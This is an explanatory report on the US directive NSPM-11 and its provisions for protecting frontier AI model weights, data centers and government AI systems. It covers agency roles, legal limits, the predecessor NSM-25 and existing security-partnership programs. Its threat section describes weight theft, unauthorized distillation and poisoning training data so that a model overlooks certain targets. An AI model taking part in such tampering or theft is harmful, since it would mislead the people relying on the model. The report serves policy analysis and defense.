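# NSPM-11 and the protection of frontier AI models and data centers

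## Background: what the directive is and what it is meant to protect

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) is a directive that President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026. Most of it instructs the US military and intelligence agencies to buy, adapt and use artificial intelligence faster. A smaller part directs several of the same agencies to help keep the most advanced American AI out of foreign hands and to secure the AI systems that the government runs.

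Protecting American models seems to be a smaller part of the memorandum than Government Executive (2026), a trade publication for federal officials, suggested when it described the document as focusing heavily on that goal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four policy "pillars" (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and covers help for private AI companies in one paragraph, Section 4(c). The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, gives that help a single sentence. It offers the help to "willing" companies, a wording that reflects a legal limit on what a document of this kind can do.

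### What a presidential memorandum can do

A presidential memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. National security directives became an important policy tool after the Second World War, and their name changes with the administration. Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, while Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs). Many directives stay secret for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), a short guide for members of Congress. NSPM-11 is public, apart from a classified annex.

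*Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, a Department of Justice opinion from 2000, concludes that a directive like NSPM-11 has the same legal force as an executive order, and that both stay in effect after a change of president until a president acts to change them. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal survey for Congress, a directive has legal effect only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power in question. Trump has that power over the agencies, but he would generally need a statute to command a private company, and NSPM-11 cites none that would let him tell an AI developer how to guard its models.

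The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems. Trump can, for example, order its director to offer an AI company help against hackers, and a director who disobeys can lose the job. The company can decline the offer without breaking any rule.

The directive puts more pressure on companies that sell to the government. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026), and Trump directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the pillars. But they mostly concern the AI that agencies buy and use, so a developer is under this pressure to secure everything else it owns only to the extent that a contract covers it.

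The memorandum also provides no money. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and Section 7(b) makes all of NSPM-11 subject to the availability of appropriations. Agencies can spend existing funds for the purposes Congress set, but a large new program, such as security surveys of private data centers across the country, would probably need a new budget line. Congress can also deny funding to a directive it opposes. Richards cites a 2009 spending law that denied funds for one section of an executive order on federal regulation.

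Under Section 7(c), NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that asks for help and gets none cannot sue under it, and neither can an outside group over a missed deadline. Pressure to deliver has to come from the president's staff, or from Congress through hearings and budgets. A later president can also revoke NSPM-11 with a signature, as Trump used NSPM-11 to revoke the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

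### Models, weights and data centers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model that qualifies today may not qualify in a year. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a policy group critical of the administration, puts the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the companies building such models. NSPM-11 does not define the term. Section 4(c) covers the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", which leaves agencies to decide which companies and products that includes.

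Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, or more, runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it, and uses computers to adjust the numbers slightly until the output improves. The resulting numbers are, for most practical purposes, the model, and they fit in a set of files. Producing those files can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

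Ordinary customers never receive these files. They send a question over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. For those models theft of the weights is not a concern, though tampering still is.)

The computers are housed in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips, with the electricity, cooling and network connections to keep them running. Developers train and run their models there, so the weights are stored on machines inside these buildings. Google operates its own data centers, while Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on capacity rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. One company may therefore own the weights, another the building and the chips, and a third the power supply. An agency's agreement with the developer does not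 by itself cover the people who control the doors, the cooling plant or the maintenance staff.

The government is mainly a customer of the AI companies, though an increasingly close one. In May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet. So some of the AI that needs protecting already runs on systems that agencies control.

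### Four dangers

An insider or a hacker could steal a model's weights. For example, an engineer at an AI company might take money from a foreign intelligence service and copy the weight files to a server abroad. A hacker could also break into the company's network and copy them. Either way, the attacker would have an exact copy of the model, and later security improvements could not undo the theft.

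Distillation copies a model's behavior without taking its weights. A rival laboratory opens many customer accounts, asks the model millions of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. In April 2026, the White House described Chinese laboratories doing this to American models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The imitation is usually weaker than the original in some respects. Locks and firewalls around the weights do nothing to stop distillation, because the rival uses the same channel as every paying customer. NSPM-11 refers to "malicious" distillation attacks. The adjective limits the target to unauthorized copying, since developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

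An attacker at a data center may want to steal information or do damage. Suppose a technician who services the cooling system works for a foreign government. He could attach a small device to the network to eavesdrop, or he could shut off the cooling during a training run and force the chips to stop. Such sabotage delays the owner without giving the attacker the model, and the delay may be enough if the two countries are racing each other.

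Tampering with a model that the government uses can be harder to notice than any of these. For example, an intelligence agency might adapt a commercial model to search satellite photographs. If someone slipped doctored images into the training data, the model could learn to overlook one type of missile launcher. Nothing would have been stolen, every other function would work, and analysts would go on trusting the results. NSPM-11 is concerned here with suppliers as well as foreign adversaries. It requires agencies to make sure that a commercial supplier cannot disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

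These dangers overlap, since a spy inside a data center may well steal the weights too, but they need separate treatment because a measure that works against one can be useless against another. NSPM-11's definition of "AI security" only partly helps to distinguish them. It covers three standard goals of computer security for AI systems: confidentiality (keeping secrets in), integrity (keeping unauthorized changes out) and availability (keeping the system running). Theft of weights violates confidentiality, tampering violates integrity, and sabotage violates availability. Distillation fits the definition poorly because the company chose to sell each answer the rival collects, and the harm comes from the scale and purpose of the collection.

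Legal authority also differs between government and private systems. The president's orders bind the people responsible for systems the government runs, but companies can refuse the help agencies offer for private models and data centers. The directive is therefore strongest against tampering with government AI and weaker against the other three dangers, where most of the valuable property is privately owned.

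### The executive order signed three days earlier

NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409 deal with different problems but are easy to confuse. Both concern frontier models and security, and both give the NSA a leading role. Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it on June 5, the day he signed NSPM-11.

The order came after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave a preview version to about 150 organizations and experts in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The administration wanted to learn of such abilities before a model became widely available.

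*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director uses the testing process, after consulting other officials, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Under another clause, none of this authorizes a mandatory license or permit to develop or release a model. Other sections deal with the cyber defense of government networks, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the prosecution of criminals who use AI to break into computers.

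Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that, contrary to much of the press coverage, the 30 days end when a model is released to other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The scheme is also only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said in comments quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse the "covered" label, which is based on a secret test the company cannot contest.

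Critics doubt that even the access is voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, for all foreign nationals, and the public lost access to both until July 1. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in all but name. That is a strong description of how companies now have to behave, but the compulsion came from the Commerce Department's separate power over exports. The order invokes no statute, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme without one. NSPM-11 invokes no statute either, and export controls would be an awkward substitute, because they restrict who may receive a model and do not readily translate into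 instructions on how a company should vet its staff or monitor its network.

Outsiders cannot check how the framework works. The administration finalized it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models it covers among those that outsiders could not answer. The administration then refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Staffing is also in doubt. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the framework, has lost a third of its staff, and that the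 order contains no plan for staffing the work.

The protective clauses of NSPM-11 deal with threats to a model, whereas the testing scheme deals with the harm a model could do to others. The NSA would examine under the order whether Mythos can break into a bank, and under NSPM-11 it would help Anthropic stop someone from stealing Mythos. Testing requires access to the model, but protecting it requires knowledge of the company's networks, employees and suppliers, and of the buildings where its chips run. A model that is poor at hacking could escape the "covered" label and still be both poorly defended and well worth stealing for other reasons.

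The order overlaps with NSPM-11 because its stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, and any access the government gets comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Those requirements matter because each new party with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to reach it. The test results could also help agencies decide whom to protect first, since a stolen model does more damage if it is good at hacking. NSPM-11 does not direct agencies to use the results that way. It does not contain the term "covered frontier model", which was three days old when Trump signed the memorandum.

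## What the directive orders, and which agency does what

NSPM-11 sets out security duties in four sections, among orders about hiring, training and procurement. Agencies must secure the AI they use, offer help to companies that own advanced AI, and plan new high-security computing facilities.

In NSPM-11, the "national security enterprise" means the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. A national security system is a government information system for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. The Committee on National Security Systems, a small group of senior officials, writes the security rules for these systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management.

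The table lists the security tasks in the White House text. NSPM-11 does not define "in coordination with" or "consultation," but in federal usage, coordinating with another office usually means working with it on the result, while consulting it means asking for its views.

| What it protects | Task and clause | Lead officials | Others involved | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that companies own | Partnerships with willing companies, 4(c) | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA Director | President's science adviser (consulted) | October 3 |
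| AI the government uses | Reliable, secure and controllable AI, 2(c) | The whole national security enterprise | None named | None |
| AI the government uses | Policy for governing AI in national security systems, 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems, OMB Director | Science adviser (coordination); intelligence agencies (consulted) | September 3 |
| AI the government uses | Joint strategy and baseline security practices, 5(e) | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War, NSA Director | Secretaries of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury (coordination) | October 3 |
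| AI the government uses | Standard testing methods, 5(f) | Secretary of War through the NSA Director; Director of National Intelligence | Science adviser and National Cyber Director (review) | October 3 |
| New government facilities | Roadmap for advanced computing, 4(b) | Science adviser, OMB Director | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA Director (coordination); other agencies (consulted) | September 3 |
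| The US position against foreign AI | Intelligence on foreign AI, 4(e) | Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies (coordination) | None |
| The US position against foreign AI | Strategy for working with allies, 4(e) | Secretary of State | Director of National Intelligence (consulted) | None |
| Not public | Classified annex, 3(d) | None named | None named | September 3 |

Some summaries get the dates wrong. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a staff digest on a military affairs website, lists the computing roadmap as due in 120 days. The correct deadline is 90 days, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) states. The digest also gives a 90-day deadline for the order on ending contracts, which has none.

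### AI that companies own

Section 4(c) requires the four lead officials to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The requirement applies only to the officials, so companies may decline. Because the officials' role is to help, companies that accept remain in charge of their own defenses.

The clause then lists what a partnership may include:

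- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts play the attacker to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that which the government gives its military suppliers

The words "may include" make every item on the list optional. Officials could plausibly claim to have complied by arranging a quarterly threat briefing for two developers or by building a program that covers every large data center in the country. The clause doesn't set a minimum number of companies or a level of security that partners must reach.

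Malicious distillation is the only attack that Section 4(c) names, and NSPM-11 does not use the words "weights" or "theft" anywhere. Agencies can still help a developer protect its weights, since the most "cutting-edge AI technologies" presumably include them. But an official with a small staff and a four-month deadline may well start with the threat the president named, even though stolen weights are usually worth more to a rival.

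News coverage made the clause sound stronger than it is. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that Trump was directing agencies to "guard" frontier models and their data centers, and to work with companies on security protocols against theft and copying. NSPM-11 does not mention security protocols for companies. An agency that guarded a model would also control access to the machines and answer for a theft, whereas in a partnership the agency contributes information, advice or people and the company still answers for the theft. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* also describes an order to protect models from theft, but it quotes the word "willing" and more accurately calls the framework voluntary for companies and mandatory for agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet*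 (2026) is closer to the text than either article because it uses the verb "offers" for the partnerships.

Section 4(c) also leaves open which of the four officials is in charge. Agencies have to coordinate their approaches to industry only "when practicable". A developer could hear from the NSA about hackers, from the Department of Energy about a data center and from an intelligence office about a suspicious job applicant, and each might want its own agreement. The NSA Director takes part through the NSA's AI Security Center, and the other three officials all outrank him, so Small Wars Journal overstates the Center's role when it describes it as the formal center of AI defense across the enterprise.

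### AI that the government uses

Trump's orders are stricter for AI that agencies use. Under Section 2(c), the national security enterprise must ensure that all the AI it adopts is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Section 6 defines these terms. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside the conditions its designers intended. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. Section 2(c) also requires security testing and contains the rule against suppliers disabling a system that the military depends on.

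The directive calls for three documents to turn these broad goals into working rules. Section 3(c) calls for a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy and guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices", meaning a minimum for the whole enterprise. Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of testing AI, including ways to verify that a high-security system meets its requirements and to keep it secure as it ages.

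The definition of "AI security" has most effect on the baseline, because Section 5(e) is the only clause that uses the term outside the name of the NSA's center. The definition covers protection across the "AI technology stack", from design through deployment. The stack includes chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks; the systems that prepare and label data; and the models, their security tools and the finished applications. A baseline that followed the definition would cover much more than the model. For example, it would cover the work of a firm that an agency hired to label satellite photographs for training, and the agency could write the baseline into the firm's contract.

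The three lead officials must write the baseline and submit it to four officials in the president's office for review, but NSPM-11 does not expressly tell agencies to adopt it. Section 3(e) requires agencies to bring their policies into line with NSPM-11 once the guidance under Section 3 is out, but Section 5(e) has no similar requirement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump issued a week later, could make the baseline binding on some agencies. It requires every agency that owns or operates a national security system to comply with directives from the Committee on National Security Systems. If the Committee adopts the baseline, those agencies must follow it.

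Section 6 of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as detecting, analyzing and recovering from failures, data leaks and attacks, but no operative clause in the public text uses the term. It may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it.

The same model can fall under both the strict rules and the voluntary ones. If a developer supplies a model to an intelligence agency that runs it on a classified network, the agency must secure that copy. The developer keeps the original on its own servers, where the government can only offer help. The strict rules for the classified copy don't protect the original, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights would do better to attack whichever copy had weaker defenses.

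### New facilities, foreign AI and the annex

Section 4(b) required the science adviser and the OMB Director to produce a roadmap by September 3 for giving the whole enterprise enough computing power. The roadmap "should include" advanced computing facilities with high security requirements and a test range for national security uses of AI. Construction has no deadline and depends on money from Congress. NSPM-12 also requires a report by September 10 on cloud computing for classified work at civilian agencies, to be coordinated with the roadmap.

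Section 4(e) tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. This covers the technology, its uses and foreign governments' AI policies. The work could help protect American models. For example, an analyst studying a new Chinese model might find signs that it was trained on an American model's answers, and the NSA could then warn the American developer. But Section 4(e) does not assign the task of finding out which foreign spies are targeting American AI companies. The Secretary of State must develop a strategy for sharing the findings on foreign AI with allies, and neither this task nor the Director's has a deadline.

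Under section 3(d), a classified annex is due within 90 days, but the section does not name the official who must issue it. The annex may contain security tasks that are not in the public text, so an agency's absence from the public text is weak evidence that it has no role.

### The agencies and their roles

The director of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, has two roles. As head of the agency, he takes part in the company partnerships through the AI Security Center, but he can only offer help. The Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors and other companies, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work.

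Rudd is also the National Manager for national security systems, a role in which he can give orders. NSPM-12 lets him send an emergency directive to the head of an agency when a system faces a substantial threat, or when intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack it. He can order any lawful action, including on a system that a contractor runs for the agency. If a foreign service were tampering with a model on a classified network, Rudd could tell the agency to disconnect it. He could not use this power over the servers where a developer trains its next commercial model. NSPM-11 invokes his authority as National Manager for the baseline practices and for a plan to let agencies exchange data and models, but not for the company partnerships.

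NSPM-12 also limits the role of the National Manager, who used to issue standing directives as well as emergency ones. The Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days to decide which standing directives to keep and move into its own rules. Rudd is one of its four members, along with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the OMB Director, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. A lasting security rule for government AI therefore needs more than the NSA's approval.

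The Secretary of War is Rudd's superior, since the NSA belongs to the Department of War. The Secretary co-leads the partnerships, the baseline and the testing methods. As Horizon points out, the department is also a dominant buyer of military technology and has a very large research budget, so it is a natural source of money for the joint research in Section 4(c).

The Department of Energy co-leads the partnerships but only coordinates on the baseline. It runs 17 national laboratories, three of which (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design nuclear weapons and have classified facilities. It also has experience with AI developers. In 2024 the department and Anthropic carried out the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, according to Horizon.

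The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, has the most lead roles in the table: the partnerships, the intelligence on foreign AI, the baseline and the testing methods.

Homeland Security has a much smaller part. Its secretary's only security role is to coordinate on the baseline. NSPM-11 does not mention the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which gives security guidance to the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The omission is surprising because a large data center has many of the same problems as other industrial sites. Section 4(c) does not stop the four lead officials from involving CISA, but the agency may have little capacity to spare because it is short of staff and on its third acting director.

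The president's advisers mostly review other people's work, but the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, co-leads the computing roadmap. The four lead officials must also consult him on the partnerships. The National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, reviews the baseline and the testing methods with a staff of a few dozen.

The Department of Commerce is not among the memorandum's 15 addressees and has no task in it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers. Horizon reports that some observers were surprised that Commerce had so little to do. A developer may therefore deal with Commerce about testing a model and with the NSA about protecting it, and NSPM-11 assigns no one to coordinate the two.

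NSPM-11 is addressed to the FBI's director, among others, but none of its security clauses mentions the bureau. Government Executive and The Next Web both list the FBI among the agencies that must build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Section 2(a) gives that duty to the whole national security enterprise, which includes the FBI because of its intelligence work. Those relationships are meant to get advanced models to government staff quickly, while Section 4(c) covers protecting the companies. The bureau is the lead federal agency for investigating computer intrusions, so a developer that discovered a theft would probably call it first, and the bureau could investigate without relying on NSPM-11.

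The list of addressees does not reliably show who does the work. It omits Rudd, although five clauses assign him a role.

### What changed from Biden's memorandum

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is 21 pages long, while NSPM-11 is about six. Much of the extra length concerns the risks of AI and limits on its use.

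Trump's NSPM-11 is stronger than Biden's NSM-25 on direct help to companies, though both rely on voluntary cooperation. Section 3.2 of NSM-25 made it government policy to protect the AI property of companies and universities from foreign intelligence services, and to help them "as necessary". It did not set a date or name an official to do this. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 assigns the job to four officials, sets a deadline and lists the services. It also mentions distillation, which Biden's text did not.

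It is weaker on working out what to protect and from whom. NSM-25 expressly classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", a term for information that would make a model much cheaper to recreate or use if someone other than its developer had it. Its definition of AI security included theft and physical attack. NSPM-11 keeps neither definition, and it also drops three tasks that went with them:

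- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff had 90 days to review whether the government's intelligence priorities covered foreign spying on the American AI industry.
- The same office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to keep reducing those risks.
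- The committee that reviews foreign investment in American businesses had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques, weights or similar secrets.

The investment committee can still ask that question under its own legal powers, and some of the intelligence work may continue under other orders. But agencies can no longer cite NSM-25 when they request staff for this work.

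Other parts survived in a changed form. Biden told the National Manager to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance within 150 days for AI in national security systems, and expressly required agencies to follow it. Trump's baseline has more authors and does not expressly require agencies to follow it. Biden told the military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they built computing facilities, whereas Trump asked for one plan covering all of them. NSM-25 also required the main agencies to report their actions to the president every year for at least five years. NSPM-11 does not require equivalent reports on the company partnerships.

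The largest shift is from civilian agencies to military and intelligence ones. Biden's NSM-25 made Commerce's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's primary contact for developers on voluntary safety and security testing. It also asked CISA and the FBI, alongside the Pentagon and the NSA, to publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities where appropriate. Trump's NSPM-11 includes none of these civilian roles. NSM-25 had the NSA's AI Security Center test whether models could help hackers, while NSPM-11 has it help companies protect their models.

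In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz disagree about how significant this is. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, argues that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body and that Trump has brought it in-house. This is only partly true of NSPM-11. Biden's memorandum already left agencies to evaluate any AI they were considering for national security use, and Section 5(f) of NSPM-11 covers the same kind of testing. Nothing in NSPM-11 replaces Commerce's separate job of finding out whether a new model is dangerous before its public release, though Executive Order 14409 covers part of that job.

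Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change, apart from the rhetoric. He points out that both presidents emphasize human responsibility for military AI. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that he did not see a dramatic break either, and he praised the memorandum's attention to testing and control.

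Small Wars Journal, by contrast, describes a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, objects that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others, and that NSPM-11 has none. EPIC is right about the memorandum itself, but the governance policy due under Section 3(c) could restore some of those limits.

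*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the partnerships tie AI laboratories, cloud companies and data center operators more closely to the security agencies and leave companies less say over their own safety limits. Section 4(c) takes no decision away from a company, so the claim about safety limits fits the contract rules better than the partnerships. The claim about closer ties is harder to dismiss, since the help comes from military, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies.

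On protection, Horowitz's reading is accurate about the legal method, because both presidents relied on companies to cooperate. It is less accurate about the agencies a company has to deal with. Some jobs at Commerce's testing center involve only unclassified work, according to Horizon, while jobs at the NSA generally require a full security clearance, which can take a year or more to get.

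## What agencies can offer AI companies, and how a partnership works

Officials are largely free to design a partnership under Section 4(c) as they choose. They could model it on two voluntary programs through which the government already gives free security help to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military.

The NSA runs one of the two programs from its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, a web page for contractors, lists what the program provides. An NSA official quoted by MeriTalk put enrollment at more than 1,000 companies, out of about 300,000 in the defense industrial base. The Department of War runs the other program, and its Cyber Crime Center does the daily work. Terry Kalka, who directs that work, described the program to Host (2026) in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*.

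| | NSA services | Pentagon program |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Companies with a Department of War contract or subcontract, or with access to its non-public information | Defense contractors with an unclassified computer system that holds sensitive defense information |
| Companies enrolled | More than 1,000 | About 1,300 in May 2026 |
| Cost to the company | None | A few hundred dollars for an encrypted email certificate |
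| Main help | Threat intelligence, web filtering, scans for weaknesses, automated break-in tests | Threat intelligence, scans by vetted researchers, network monitoring, incident analysis |

Each program reaches well under 1 percent of the defense industrial base. Such low coverage would matter less for frontier AI, because so few companies build it. Perhaps a dozen agreements would cover the leading developers and the cloud companies that host their models.

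Eligibility is a bigger obstacle. The companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on classified military networks probably qualify for the NSA's services, but a developer with no military business does not, however valuable its model. Section 4(c) does not require a company to do military business, so agencies could open the existing programs to AI companies or build a parallel one. Opening the Pentagon program would require a new regulation, like the one the Department of Defense (2024) issued to admit more contractors. It might also require new money, since the department funds the NSA's services to protect its own information.

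### The agreement

To join, a company emails the NSA and signs a simple form once the NSA confirms that it qualifies. The NSA reports that enrollment sometimes takes less than 30 minutes. Each partner also signs a nondisclosure agreement, according to an NSA official quoted by ClearanceJobs.

The Pentagon program uses a standard "Framework Agreement", and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015) sets its main terms. Either side can leave at any time. The company does not have to act on anything the government tells it, and it pays for any changes it makes. Membership is not meant to help or hurt its bids for contracts. An AI developer could easily accept these terms.

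The terms on the company's information are harder to accept. The government must protect trade secrets and try to leave them out of anything it passes on. But it may give what it learns to law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators, to organizations that the threat could affect, and to support contractors who have signed nondisclosure agreements. If a journalist or a competitor files a freedom-of-information request for the material, the government must notify the company, but the regulation does not guarantee that the government will refuse.

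Whether or not they join, contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects a system that holds sensitive defense information, or their ability to provide support the military has designated as critical. They must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, give the department access to further information or equipment for forensic analysis. The government can use the incident report for any lawful purpose, subject to other legal limits.

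That duty could easily fail to cover the theft of a model. If hackers copied the weights from a developer's research network but never touched the separate system where the company keeps its Pentagon documents, the 72-hour rule would probably not apply. The NSA's program would not fill the gap, because its members do not have to report incidents to the center. An agreement under Section 4(c) would need its own clause on stolen weights, and the developer could reject that clause.

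Outsiders may never learn which companies have signed. In August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the government's separate model-testing program without naming the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Companies may want the same discretion about these partnerships, since foreign customers could be uneasy about a supplier that works with an American spy agency.

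### Threat intelligence

The NSA can intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications, so it may learn of an attack while the attackers are still preparing it. A company can't do this, though it can watch its own network and buy reports from security firms.

For example, the NSA might discover that a foreign hacking unit has registered a web address that looks like a developer's login page. The NSA passes the address to the developer, which blocks it and searches old records for any employee who has already visited it. If one has, the developer can reset that person's account and tell the NSA what the hackers did next. The NSA can then look for the same methods at other companies.

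Kalka told Host that 95 percent of the Pentagon program's threat data is unavailable from commercial sources. That is the program's own figure, and rare information is not always useful. Still, it supports the basic case for a partnership, which is that companies get some information they can't buy. In return, a company may have to reveal after a breach which accounts the attackers reached, what they took and how long they went unnoticed. The Cyber Crime Center removes the company's name before it warns others, and Kalka says this builds trust.

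The best information is often classified. To receive it electronically under the Pentagon program, a company needs a facility clearance at the Secret level or above, approved storage, an account for handling encryption equipment, and access to the department's secure communications. Developers that already do classified work may have all of this in at least one office. Others would have to go through a long process before they could receive classified warnings this way.

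Even the unclassified material comes with restrictions that suit an aircraft manufacturer better than an AI laboratory:

- Only US citizens inside the company may see it, unless the government grants an exception.
- The company may use it only on systems in the United States, again with exceptions.
- The company can't pass it to anyone outside without permission. A developer that rents its computers could not simply forward a warning to the cloud company that owns them.
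- The company can't build the information into its products. A developer that sells an AI tool for detecting hackers could not train the tool on it.

The citizenship rule is probably the most awkward of these. If the engineer who runs a developer's intrusion detection is British, the government's warning has to go to someone else, who may not know what to do with it. Section 4(c) partnerships do not have to copy these rules, but officials who want to move fast will be tempted to reuse an agreement their lawyers have already approved.

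Public warnings avoid all of these problems. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling American models. Any engineer can read such a warning, but so can the accused companies, which limits how much detail the agencies can safely include.

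### The law that protects companies when they share

Companies that share information about an attack take some legal risk. Customers might sue a company for giving the government data about them, and competitors that exchange information may violate antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks by protecting companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. It also exempts what they share from disclosure requirements.

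Congress has let the act lapse twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. During a lapse, companies can still share information, but the act does not protect anything new they share.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal of the information sharing law only with a provision that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a dispute that has little to do with AI. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill includes one. The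 administration's own cyber officials want an extension without added provisions.

So far the uncertainty seems to have done modest damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share information or from sharing more. That is a poor sign for Section 4(c), since many of the relationships it calls for would be new.

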